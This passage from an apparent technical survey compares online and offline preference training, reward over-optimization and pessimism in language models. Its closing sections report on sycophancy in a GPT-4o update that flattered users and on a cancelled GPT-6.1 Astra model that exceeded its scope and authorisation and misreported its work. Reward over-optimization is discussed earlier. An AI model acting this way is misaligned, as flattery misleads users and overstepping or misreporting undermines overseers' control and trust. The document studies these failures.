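Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, give an explanation that doesn't depend on coverage. They first prove that, however poor the coverage, online and offline training have the same solutions if the reward class and policy class represent the same reward functions, optimization is exact, and the policy class contains the relevant optimum. This result is consistent with Song and colleagues' separation between the two methods, which assumes that RLHF's rewards are bounded and DPO's implicit rewards are not, so the two classes represent different reward functions.

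Real training still shows a gap between online and offline methods, which Swamy and colleagues attribute to checking an answer being easier than producing one. A reader can recognize a good summary without being able to write it. If neural networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions, a reward model can learn a simple rule for judging responses from limited data. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple rule, while DPO searches among all policies.

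For example, suppose there are a thousand simple reward functions and 10^12 policies. In typical bounds, the amount of data needed grows with the natural logarithm of the number of candidates, which is 6.9 for the reward functions and 27.6 for the policies. Searching only the simple reward functions would then require about a quarter as many comparisons as searching all the policies.

The experiments in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* trained Pythia models with DPO's loss, both online and offline, and used GPT-4o to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. For online DPO, the current model wrote 25 responses to each prompt, and a reward model trained on the original comparisons picked the best and worst as a pair.

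| Training | Win rate, 1.4B | Win rate, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | Not reported |
| Online DPO from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The online and offline data differed in more than freshness. The offline pairs came from many different policies, whereas the online pairs came from the model about to be trained and had the largest available difference in reward. A further experiment suggests that the source of the responses matters. When the fine-tuned 1.4B model wrote the offline pairs and GPT-4o labeled them, offline DPO reached 56.8%, close to the 58.8% of online DPO from the same starting point, though using GPT-4o as both labeler and judge may have contributed to this result. Training the offline model further with online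 DPO raised its score to 65.2%, so new samples from the improved model appeared to help, although the final model also trained for longer.

More direct evidence suggests that judging summaries is relatively simple. A 1.4B reward model selected among summaries written by a 6.9B model about as well as a 6.9B reward model did. Separate reward models also predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards did.

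The strongest tests are designed to remove the difference in difficulty between checking a summary and writing one. In one, which used two-word summaries, online DPO scored 23.2% and offline DPO 21.9%, a much smaller gap than before. Coverage theory could also predict this, because the maximum length was 5 tokens instead of 53, so density ratios compounded over fewer tokens. If the KL divergence per token were 0.85, as in Song and colleagues' smaller DPO model, the lower bound on the coverage coefficient would be about 70 for 5 tokens, compared with 3.2 × 10^19 for the full-length summaries.

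The other test kept the usual length but rewarded overlap with a hidden reference summary. A perfect judge would then need the reference, and could produce a perfect summary by copying it. Online DPO scored 0.352 and offline DPO 0.354, so the gap disappeared as predicted. Response length doesn't explain this result as easily. But the offline pairs now came from the starting model and were the best and worst of 25 responses, two advantages that only the online pairs had in the first experiment. A reward model also has no access to the references for new prompts, and Shi and colleagues showed that a misspecified reward model can by itself remove RLHF's advantage.

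*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* also objects to Song and colleagues' explanation because a gap remained even though online and offline DPO used the same regularizer. This objection is weak because the same regularizer restrains different behavior when it is applied to different responses, and that difference is central to Song and colleagues' argument.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) challenges another part of the rival account by proving that a policy can judge answers correctly through its implicit reward without becoming good at producing them. Suppose π_ref solves a puzzle once in a billion attempts. Multiplying the probability of every correct answer by 2.7 and rescaling gives every correct answer a higher implicit reward than any incorrect one, but the new policy still solves the puzzle only about three times in a billion. So DPO's poor performance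 as a judge doesn't follow simply from the difficulty of writing good answers, though judging through a policy could still take more data to learn.

### Coverage that improves during training

In the January 2026 theorem described earlier, Kim and colleagues attribute online DPO's advantage to coverage that improves with each round. Their coverage constant compares how much response features vary under the target policy and under the policy that generates the data.

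Let r be the distance between the current policy's parameters and the target's, and let C(r) be the worst coverage of the target by any policy within that distance. If each round uses n comparisons, the theorem has roughly the form

(next distance)² ≤ A · C(r)/n

where A collects the other factors. C(r) is never more than e^(2r), so it falls quickly as the policy approaches the target. For example, set A to 1, start at r = 5 and suppose C(r) = e^(2r). With 22,000 comparisons per round, the bound on the distance falls to 1, then 0.018, then 0.007, after 66,000 comparisons in total. If all the data came from the starting policy, C would stay at 22,000 and the same formula would require about 470 million comparisons.

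The actual A is much larger. With 100 features and β = 0.2, it is at least 700 million even in the best case, not counting a logarithmic factor. The same example would need more than 15 trillion comparisons in each round. The theorem shows how online training can improve its own data, but it doesn't provide a usable estimate of how many comparisons a developer needs.

Kim and colleagues also found that online training worked better. They trained a Pythia model on Reddit summaries for five rounds, using a 6.9B reward model to label new pairs in each round. The offline version made five passes over the first round's pairs. Averaged over five runs, online DPO improved substantially, while offline DPO leveled off early and then got worse.

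They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Training | Win rate, adjusted for length | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 31.97% | 31.37% |
| Offline DPO, three passes | 41.26% | 41.18% |
| Online DPO, one round | 39.83% | 37.64% |
| Online DPO, two rounds | 43.16% | 40.99% |
| Online DPO, three rounds | 45.44% | 43.54% |

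These results agree with the theory but do not test its mechanism, because they do not show whether coverage improved. In the summary experiment, online training also had five times as many labeled pairs. A closer test would give offline training the same number of pairs, all sampled from the starting policy. The labels came from a separate reward model, so in these experiments, unlike those of Tang and Swamy, each new pair could add information.

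Kim and colleagues correctly predicted that long runs of REBEL, another online method, would degrade. REBEL measures its KL penalty from the previous round's policy instead of the original one. If every round reaches its optimum, K rounds have the same effect as dividing β by K, so the policy concentrates on fewer and fewer responses. REBEL's adjusted win rate on chat peaked at 43.81% after three rounds and fell slightly to 42.90% after five.

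### Cases where fresh samples do not help

Other recent comparisons show that the advantage of online training depends on the model and the reward. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) found that online data consistently gave a 3B Llama model a higher win rate than offline data. For an 8B model, online training performed more steadily but only matched the best offline checkpoints.

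*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that a model's own responses were three times as effective as a fixed dataset for Llama-3 but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. It proposes that models first benefit from diverse data and later from high-quality data. Coverage could explain the results in a similar way, because if a model rarely writes good responses, a dataset from other models may cover a good policy better than its own samples do. Kim and colleagues' theorem requires a minimum batch size, so it doesn't imply that small batches of a weak model's own responses will help.

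Online training did worse than offline training in *CroCo* (2026), which studied preference learning across languages. The same reward model labeled the data for both methods. Offline DPO gained about 0.6 over the baseline by step 200 and kept that gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline. The paper attributes this to the policy exploiting biases in an external reward model. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Kim and colleagues also used external reward models and found that online training did better. The results could differ because reward models vary in how accurate they remain on the responses that online training produces.

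## Experiments on over-optimization and pessimism

Theory predicts that the true quality of a model's outputs rises and then falls as the model is optimized more strongly for an imperfect reward, and that pessimism can prevent the fall. Experimenters can test both predictions without knowing any coverage constant if they can measure true quality. The first prediction has held up well in experiments with weak reward models. The evidence for pessimism is more mixed, because its largest advantages come from comparisons with badly tuned alternatives.

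### A reward model in place of people

The standard experiment on over-optimization is in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Measuring true quality would have taken too many human labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They generated 100,000 pairs of responses from the starting policy and always labeled the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They used 90% of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized policies against each proxy with best-of-N or PPO and tracked the gold score.

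The gold score rose and then fell as optimization continued. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that two formulas fit the change in gold score:

best-of-N: d · (a − b · d)

PPO: d · (a − b · ln d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the reward model. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, for example, the gold score under best-of-N peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to about 1,400 responses, and returns to its starting level when N is about 200 billion.

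Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores for N up to 60,000. The coefficient b fell smoothly as reward models grew, so larger ones were harder to over-optimize. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

The decline was much slower than the theoretical worst case. Between N = 1,000 and N = 60,000, the harmful term in the best-of-N bound described earlier, √(N · ε²), grows almost eightfold, while the harmful term in the fitted formula, b · d², grows only 1.7-fold. The theorem is right about the direction of the effect, but the errors of these reward models were not concentrated where they would do the most harm.

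This setup also favors the theory in one respect, because the comparisons used the starting policy's own responses. It doesn't measure how the gold reward model differs from what people want. The gold and proxy models shared an architecture, so their errors may be more alike than those of a reward model and a person.

The PPO formula also describes DPO and similar methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true quality and found that the formula had half the error of a quadratic fit. A bias towards length is not the whole problem, because penalizing long responses changed the win rate at a given KL divergence but did not eliminate over-optimization and may have made it worse.

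### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments without a KL penalty. When they varied the penalty, a stronger one made training settle at a smaller KL divergence from the initial policy, but stopping an unpenalized run at the same divergence gave about the same gold score. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold score.

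They warn that this result could be sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself, so even the runs without a penalty were somewhat constrained. The finding is consistent with the theorem that KL regularization is too weak, but the experiment doesn't test a stronger penalty.

To use early stopping, a developer needs to know when the gold score will peak. The peak depends on a and b, and estimating these requires gold scores. The proxy score can't be used to locate the peak, because it keeps rising after the gold score has started to fall. A KL limit that works for one method may be wrong for another. PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N both to improve the gold score and to over-optimize. Policy size mattered less, since the gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for a 6-billion-parameter policy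 as for a 1.2-billion-parameter one, although it improved less for the larger policy.

Under the PPO formula, retraining the reward model on fresh responses should raise the gold score. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the predicted increase is b · d · ln k, or about 1.4 when b = 0.2, d = 5 and k = 4. This prediction assumes that a and b stay the same at every stage and that the stage distances sum to d. Gao and colleagues did not test it.

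### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Over-optimization doesn't have to make true quality fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Then half of any increase in the proxy score is, on average, a real improvement, so selecting for higher proxy scores always helps. Gao and colleagues point out that this simple account can't explain why their gold scores fell. They suspect that the reward models fail on responses unlike those in their training data, although noise with a different distribution could also be the cause.

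The distribution of the reward model's largest errors determines whether a KL penalty can work. Let P(t) be the probability that the reward model overrates a response from π_ref by at least t. A policy can copy π_ref most of the time but draw from these overrated responses with probability q. This raises its score by about q · t or more through error alone, while its KL divergence from π_ref is at most q · ln(1/P(t)).

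Suppose the errors have a heavy tail, with P(t) = 1/t³. If a policy draws one response in 10,000 from those overrated by at least a million, its score rises by about 100, but its KL divergence is at most 0.004. A KL penalty would need β above 20,000 to cancel that gain. With an exponential tail, P(t) = e^(−t), the same gain requires a KL divergence of about 100, and β = 2 is more than enough to cancel it.

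Clipping the reward model's scores prevents unlimited gains, but large losses are still possible within the clipped range, as in the earlier example of the one-in-a-billion response.

As with density ratios, sampling can reveal a bad tail but can't easily rule one out, because a sample can miss very rare responses. Training can make such responses common if they come up during training or the model generalizes towards them.

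### Pessimism at inference time

Huang, Block and colleagues, who proved the bounds for best-of-N, also tested a pessimistic alternative. Their method draws N responses and gives each a weight of max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β), with λ set so the weights average 1. It then goes through the responses, accepting each with probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. As N grows, the distribution of its output approaches a fixed policy, whereas best-of-N moves further into the upper tail of the reward model's scores.

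In one of the earlier three-response examples, the reward model scores a rare, poor response just above the best one. With 1,000 samples, best-of-N almost certainly draws the rare response and picks it, and its regret is 0.09. The pessimistic method with β = 0.1 returns the rare response about 1.2% of the time, and its regret is about 0.002.

The experiments used three tasks with checkable answers: grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), and college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU. For each prompt, Huang, Block and colleagues generated about 20,000 responses and repeatedly drew subsets from them. They scored the responses with four reward models, from OASST (1.4 billion parameters) to ArmoRM (about 8 billion).

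The table shows GSM8K results with the smallest and largest reward models. Best-of-N used 8,192 responses. Each figure is the percentage change from the starting model's accuracy, so −5.61% would lower an accuracy of 80% to 75.5%.

| Starting model | Best-of-N, OASST | Pessimistic, OASST | Best-of-N, ArmoRM | Pessimistic, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.61% | +0.87% | +13.12% | +12.44% |
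| Phi-3-Small | −3.06% | +0.25% | +5.87% | +4.79% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.10% | +4.15% | +63.69% | +53.19% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.35% | +5.20% | +30.49% | +29.66% |

With OASST, best-of-N made every starting model worse, as theory predicts for a weak reward model and a large N. With ArmoRM, it made every model much better, and pessimism was a disadvantage. Across all tasks, models and reward models, only six of the 44 differences between the two methods exceed two standard errors, assuming the methods' errors are independent. Five of these favor the pessimistic method, all with OASST. The sixth is the 10.5-point advantage of best-of-N with Mistral-7B and ArmoRM. Both methods were tested on the same questions, so more differences might exceed that threshold in a paired analysis.

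The comparison also favors the pessimistic method. Huang, Block and colleagues fixed N at 8,192 for best-of-N, but reported the pessimistic method at whichever β gave the best results. The formula for β requires the coverage coefficient and reward error, which they didn't know. Choosing N by results as well would have removed best-of-N's losses relative to the starting model, because best-of-1 is the starting model. They report that best-of-N with a well-chosen N performed about as well as the pessimistic method.

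For the two Phi-3 models with OASST, the gains from pessimism were also within one standard error of zero. A pessimistic method with a large β stays close to π_ref, so it can avoid harm even when the reward model is useless. If every response has the same score, the method reproduces π_ref exactly. So if performance does not decline, that is evidence that the starting model was good, not that using the reward model improved it.

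Huang, Block and colleagues suggest that many differences were small because the true reward was either 0 or 1. The coverage coefficient and uniform coverage can then be equal, which makes best-of-N nearly optimal in theory. They expect a larger difference on tasks with finer grades of quality, such as judging a proof's correctness as well as its final answer.

This explains why best-of-N can do well with a suitable N, but not why it did so well with 8,192 responses. If π_ref is right half the time and the reward error is 0.01, the theorem's recommended N is only about ten. At N = 8,192, the harmful term in the bound is about 0.9, so the theorem provides almost no guarantee.

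The tail of the scores offers a better explanation. For one GSM8K problem, Huang, Block and colleagues plotted the scores that each reward model gave to correct and incorrect answers. With ArmoRM, the highest-scoring answer was correct. If that pattern holds, drawing more responses makes best-of-N safer, whatever the average reward error. A single problem can't show how common this is, but the ArmoRM results suggest it isn't rare.

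A smaller test on general instructions, using 128 questions from AlpacaEval 2.0 and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, was too noisy to separate the methods.

### Chi-squared regularization during training

Huang, Zhan and colleagues tested χPO, their version of DPO with a chi-squared penalty, by training a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4o compared the model's summaries with baseline summaries. The table shows win rates with standard errors over three runs.

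| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% (1.3) | 55.8% (2.1) |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% (0.6) | 50.3% (0.8) |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% (1.6) | 38.0% (0.7) |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% (1.6) | 14.7% (3.9) |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% (2.3) | 3.4% (1.5) |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% (0.8) | 0.5% (0.2) |

With the standard settings for DPO (β = 0.05 and one pass over the data), DPO and χPO performed about equally. χPO did better when the penalty was weaker or training lasted longer. This advantage is useful to a developer who can't tell which setting is best, but it isn't evidence that χPO produces a better model after careful tuning.

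The two methods also regularize by different amounts at the same β. χPO restrains the policy more because it adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. A fairer comparison would match the methods by KL divergence or give each its own best setting. The difference between the best results in the table, 56.5% and 55.8%, is well within the margin of error.

χPO did not fully prevent the decline either. At β = 0.05, its win rate fell by 8.5 points between one pass and four. Its theorem concerns the policy that exactly optimizes the training objective and doesn't mention the number of passes, so it gives no direct prediction about this fall.

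### Robust rewards and an outside test of χPO

Rashidinejad and Tian study preference data generated by models other than π_ref. In such data, a poor response might appear in only one comparison and win by chance. They construct problems with three responses in which this makes DPO fail, and also χPO when β is at most 1/3. Whatever the size of the dataset, these methods have at least about a 10% chance of losing more than 0.15 in reward, where rewards have a range of 1. This doesn't contradict χPO's guarantee, which assumes that π_ref generated the data.

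The proposed remedy, POWER, looks for a policy that does well under the least favorable reward function that still fits the comparisons. It replaces the KL penalty with an entropy term that favors spreading probability over many responses. In practice, POWER resembles DPO without π_ref, but it averages log-probabilities over the tokens in each response and adds a term for imitating preferred responses. Its guarantee requires the data to cover only the comparator policy, but it also assumes that the reward class contains r*.

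Robust rewards don't help when a good response loses by chance and training makes the model abandon it. To address this, Rashidinejad and Tian add dynamic labels, which gradually move each recorded preference towards the model's current prediction. In their simplified analysis, this protects the starting model's preferences on pairs that are rare in the data while letting the model learn from common ones. Almost every pair of long responses in a real dataset appears only once, so any distinction between rare and common pairs would have to come from how the model generalizes across similar pairs.

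The experiments tested these methods on 8-billion-parameter models from the Llama-3 family. In two settings, the preference data came from existing datasets. In the other two, the starting model wrote new responses, and a reward model picked the best and worst to form each pair. The table gives length-adjusted percentage win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. SimPO is another variant of DPO that averages log-probabilities over tokens and doesn't use π_ref.

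| Method | HelpSteer2, existing responses | UltraFeedback, existing responses | HelpSteer2, own responses | UltraFeedback, own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.02 | 4.76 | 33.41 | 33.41 |
| DPO | 18.52 | 22.53 | 40.87 | 44.20 |
| DPO with imitation loss | 18.33 | 19.11 | 39.85 | 45.98 |
| χPO | 11.06 | 13.16 | 42.10 | 44.25 |
| SimPO | 25.35 | 24.38 | 43.23 | 43.24 |
| POWER | 29.57 | 23.72 | 43.52 | 46.93 |
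| POWER with dynamic labels | 31.52 | 27.00 | 47.16 | 48.97 |

χPO did much worse than DPO on existing responses and about as well on the model's own. That pattern fits its theory, which doesn't cover data from other models. It also fits a simpler explanation. The starting models were weak in the first two settings, so a method that kept the policy close to them gave up much of the possible improvement. The experiment wasn't designed as a replication, and the team running it was proposing a competing method.

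POWER with dynamic labels had the highest score in every column, but pessimism may not be the main reason. SimPO has no comparable guarantee, yet it achieved about half of POWER's 13-point improvement over DPO in the first setting. DPO with an imitation loss, which also has a justification based on unfavorable reward functions, did worse than plain DPO in three of the four settings. A more direct test of pessimism would add only the robust-reward component to SimPO.

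### Success without explicit pessimism

Work elsewhere in reinforcement learning also shows that pessimism isn't always necessary. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) trained agents from fixed datasets without penalizing unfamiliar actions. Their method, NEUBAY, fits several models of the environment to the data and trains an agent to do well on average across them. The agent remembers what it has seen, so it can adapt to the real environment.

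Dropping the penalty risks overestimating the value of unfamiliar actions. NEUBAY reduces this risk by simulating much further ahead than most methods, often for 64 to 512 steps. An estimate of future reward then depends less on the reward predicted for after the simulation ends. With a discount factor of 0.99, that prediction has a weight of 95% after 5 steps but only 0.7% after 500. The method still accounts for uncertainty, because it stops a simulation when the environment models' predictions differ too much.

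Across 33 datasets from two standard benchmarks, NEUBAY was competitive with the leading pessimistic methods and set new records on seven. It did best on low-quality data and on medium-quality data with moderate coverage, where staying close to the data means copying mediocre behavior.

A simple example from Ni and colleagues shows where the benefit comes from. An agent chooses between two slot machines 100 times, and its dataset covers only the first, which pays out half the time. A sufficiently pessimistic agent never tries the second. Suppose the second pays out either 20% or 80% of the time, and a less cautious agent tries it ten times before choosing one machine for the remaining plays. If it chooses correctly, it gets about 3 fewer payouts than the pessimistic agent when the rate is 20% and about 30 more when the rate is 80%.

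This advantage depends on seeing the results of early choices. A language model that writes one response and gets no feedback can't recover from a bad guess this way. With only one choice, trying the second machine would be as likely to help as to hurt and would have no advantage on average. The case for dropping pessimism is therefore stronger when a model acts over many steps and sees the consequences, or when developers can collect new labels, than when a model is trained once on a fixed set of comparisons.

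## What published training recipes and released models show

Published training recipes still use offline DPO, although its guarantee requires global coverage. Developers often combine it with reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained generates the responses. *WildTrace* (2026), which tests ways of detecting a model's training data, lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the key methods in modern recipes.

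### Four open recipes

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a much larger model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a model with one billion parameters.

| Recipe | Methods, in order | Who writes the responses | Limit on how far the policy moves |
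|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Offline DPO, then reinforcement learning | Other models for DPO, then the model itself | No KL penalty in reinforcement learning, but clipped updates |
| Apertus 1.5, 8B | Reinforcement learning, then online DPO | The model itself | β = 0.1 in DPO |
| Apertus 1.5, 70B | Reinforcement learning, offline DPO, then online DPO | Other models for offline DPO, otherwise the model itself | β = 25 offline (on a per-token average) and 0.1 online |
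| DeepSeek-V3.2 | GRPO | A recent version of the model | KL penalty, weak or absent in some domains |
| Limite 1B | DPO, then reinforcement learning | For reinforcement learning, a recent version of the model | Trust region around the version that wrote the responses |

The two values of β for the 70B Apertus model differ less than they appear to, because its offline loss averages the log density ratio over tokens, while the usual DPO loss sums it. For a 250-token response, a β of 25 applied to the average is equivalent to a β of 0.1 applied to the sum.

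Olmo 3 puts DPO before reinforcement learning and Apertus 1.5 puts it after. Both report that the DPO stage improved most benchmark scores, but comparing them doesn't show which order is better, because the models, data and rewards also differ. The cause of a result can be hard to identify even within a single project. The Apertus team dropped a final training stage from the 70B model because it seemed to harm mathematical ability. After the release, they traced the harm to inconsistent tokenizer settings between two training runs.

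### Offline DPO on other models' responses

Many of Olmo 3's preference pairs combine a preferred response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a rejected response from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. DPO's theorem assumes a small reward error on π_ref's own responses. Neither response in these pairs comes from π_ref, so the theorem wouldn't apply to them even with global coverage.

The labels don't fit the theory either. The larger model's response is always labeled as better, without anyone judging the individual pair. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response that is always preferred must have an infinitely higher reward. A reward function could also fit the labels perfectly by recognizing which model wrote each response. Length is one clue, because the larger model tended to write more. In a fifth of the pairs, the preferred response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected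 one. The developers limited the difference to 100 tokens in chat data to discourage long-winded answers.

The method worked anyway. Further supervised fine-tuning on the larger Qwen3 model's responses had made the reasoning version of Olmo 3 worse, but pairing the same kind of response with poor ones improved it. The developers also tried several sources of preference data on a 7B development model:

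| Preference data | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 51.9 |
| Pairs from the previous Olmo generation | 55.5 |
| Newer pairs ranked by a GPT model | 55.4 |
| The same, with deliberately weaker rejected responses | 57.4 |
| Large-model and small-model pairs | 57.6 |
| Both of the last two | 60.4 |

Using better models to write the responses didn't help until the developers made the rejected responses worse. Coverage theory doesn't predict this, since the quality of rejected responses has little to do with whether the data include what a good policy would write. Lower label noise may partly explain it, because a judge is less likely to pick the wrong response when the two differ greatly in quality.

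DPO also raised pass@N on two mathematics competitions for every N tested, up to 32. This is mild evidence against the worry that offline DPO makes correct answers harder to find, at least for questions with a single right answer.

Scores on general chat and logic puzzles stopped improving at about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, and training on more pairs sometimes lowered them. Scores on one of the mathematics competitions were still rising at that point. The developers therefore tuned the dataset size using benchmark results.

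These results show that offline DPO can be useful without a usable guarantee, but not that offline DPO is necessary. *Olmo 3* notes that most recent open projects on reasoning models had skipped preference training, with SmolLM3 as an exception.

### Fresh and stale samples

The Apertus team tested offline and online DPO on the 8B model after supervised fine-tuning. Offline DPO barely changed the model's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions (from 80.2 to 80.0), while online DPO raised it to 86.1. This agrees with most of the controlled experiments described earlier, although the two versions also used different judges and scoring criteria.

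On the 70B model, online DPO alone produced short, brittle responses, so the team first had to train the model offline on responses from 24 other models, ranging from 0.5 to 675 billion parameters. Poor coverage may explain why. Online DPO can choose only among responses that the model already writes, and after reinforcement learning these averaged only 253 tokens. If the model rarely wrote full answers, the other models' responses could supply them. After both kinds of DPO, the average length was 495 tokens and the win rate on AlpacaEval had risen from 25.9% to 59.4%.

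Samples became stale in Limite 1B's first reinforcement learning run. The developers generated eight responses to each of 704 problems, then updated the model an average of 19 times before generating more. They used a high learning rate to see whether it would produce rapid gains. It did at first, but the model drifted too far from the version that had written the responses, and the reward eventually collapsed. They kept a checkpoint from before the collapse, at update 213.

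The run collapsed despite two safeguards, a trust region and a cap of 5 on the importance-sampling weights. The collapse was easy to notice because the measured reward fell, but the same graph would not have shown over-optimization.

Published recipes show that a method can work, but not how often it does, because developers have little reason to publish runs that never produced a usable model. If ten teams tried a method and only the three that succeeded wrote reports, readers would see three successes and no failures.

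### The KL penalty in practice

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, included a KL penalty towards the reference policy in the training loss. Some later recipes weakened or removed it. *Olmo 3* calls removing the penalty common practice and gives two reasons: removal allows larger policy changes, and it did not cause over-optimization or unstable training.

DeepSeek-V3.2 kept the KL penalty but found that the best strength depended on the domain. In mathematics, a weak penalty or none could give better results. DeepSeek-V3.2 also corrected GRPO's estimator of the KL divergence, which had given a biased gradient because the responses come from a slightly older policy than the one being updated. Training with the earlier estimator therefore did not optimize exactly the objective that the theorems describe, even when β was above zero.

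A small penalty for moving away from the reference policy can be almost the same as no penalty. *Euston* (2026) trained an 8B model to judge whether mathematical statements are true, using a penalty coefficient of 0.001 and a reward of 1 for each correct answer. GRPO averages the penalty over tokens, so if the model moved 0.85 nats per token from the reference policy, as Song and colleagues' smaller DPO model did, the penalty would be less than 0.001. *Euston* acknowledges that the model had substantial freedom to move, and treats its tests of general ability as essential for that reason.

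In Song and colleagues' analysis, only the KL penalty limits how far an RLHF policy diverges from the reference policy, so without it RLHF needs global coverage, just as DPO does. Coverage matters less when a program can check answers exactly, because the policy then has little or no reward error to exploit. This could explain why DeepSeek found the penalty unhelpful in mathematics.

The argument is weaker for Olmo 3, because an AI judge supplied the reward on the chat prompts, which made up about a fifth of the reinforcement learning data. The 32B reasoning model's scores changed unevenly during training:

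| Benchmark | After DPO | After 750 steps of reinforcement learning | After 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general chat) | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

The total fall of 9.5 points on AlpacaEval is far larger than the typical standard deviation between evaluation runs, about 1.2. It could be over-optimization, since the developers found in a separate experiment that training only on precise instructions improved that skill but worsened chat performance. It could also reflect a change in style that AlpacaEval's judge scores lower. The scores don't show whether a KL penalty would have prevented the fall, or how much it would have lowered scores on the other two benchmarks.

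Other steps still restrain a policy when the KL penalty is dropped. Olmo 3's training still clips each update, and its developers compare checkpoints on many benchmarks before choosing one. Choosing an earlier checkpoint is a form of early stopping, which worked about as well as a KL penalty in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

### What developers cite when they release a model

Olmo 3's developers chose the final checkpoint of the non-reasoning version by average benchmark score, response length and a "vibe test", in which they read the model's answers to a set of questions. *Apertus 1.5* reports benchmark averages and a fall in degenerate outputs, from 10.6% to 3.3% for the 70B model, as evidence for its preference stage. OpenAI checks new ChatGPT models with benchmark tests, hands-on testing by experts, safety evaluations and trials with a small number of users, according to its post *Expanding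 on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

None of these grounds is a coverage or realizability bound. *Olmo 3* comes closest, citing theoretical results that favor stopping preference training early. It uses them as a general reason to tune the amount of training, not to calculate a bound on regret.

These documents cover only three developers and don't include a system card, in which a company describes its safety testing for a major release. So they don't rule out that some developer has cited such a bound. That would be surprising, though, given how large the bounds are when researchers put realistic numbers into them.

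Some release decisions require the developer to rule out a bad outcome, as a guarantee would. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The evidence, however, came from internal evaluations of the model's capabilities.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

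On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update on April 28.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early view was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A small change in weights can have that effect. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have 20% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64.

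Better coverage wouldn't fix this, because the reward itself was higher for the wrong answer. More ratings of the same kind would only make the estimate of that reward more precise. A theorem could correctly guarantee low regret on the combined reward while the model became worse for its users.

OpenAI's tests also did not prevent the release. Benchmark results generally looked good, and users in the small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test specifically for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let behavior problems block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative.

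### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra release

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal test results. The model was due to appear in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". She had the same concern about how it told users what work it had done. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on evaluations of both.

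These reports don't describe how OpenAI trained the model, so outsiders can't tell whether preference learning, poor coverage or something else caused the problem. They do show that a developer can detect some failures without knowing any coverage constant. Unlike in the GPT-4o case, OpenAI had tests for the behavior that went wrong.

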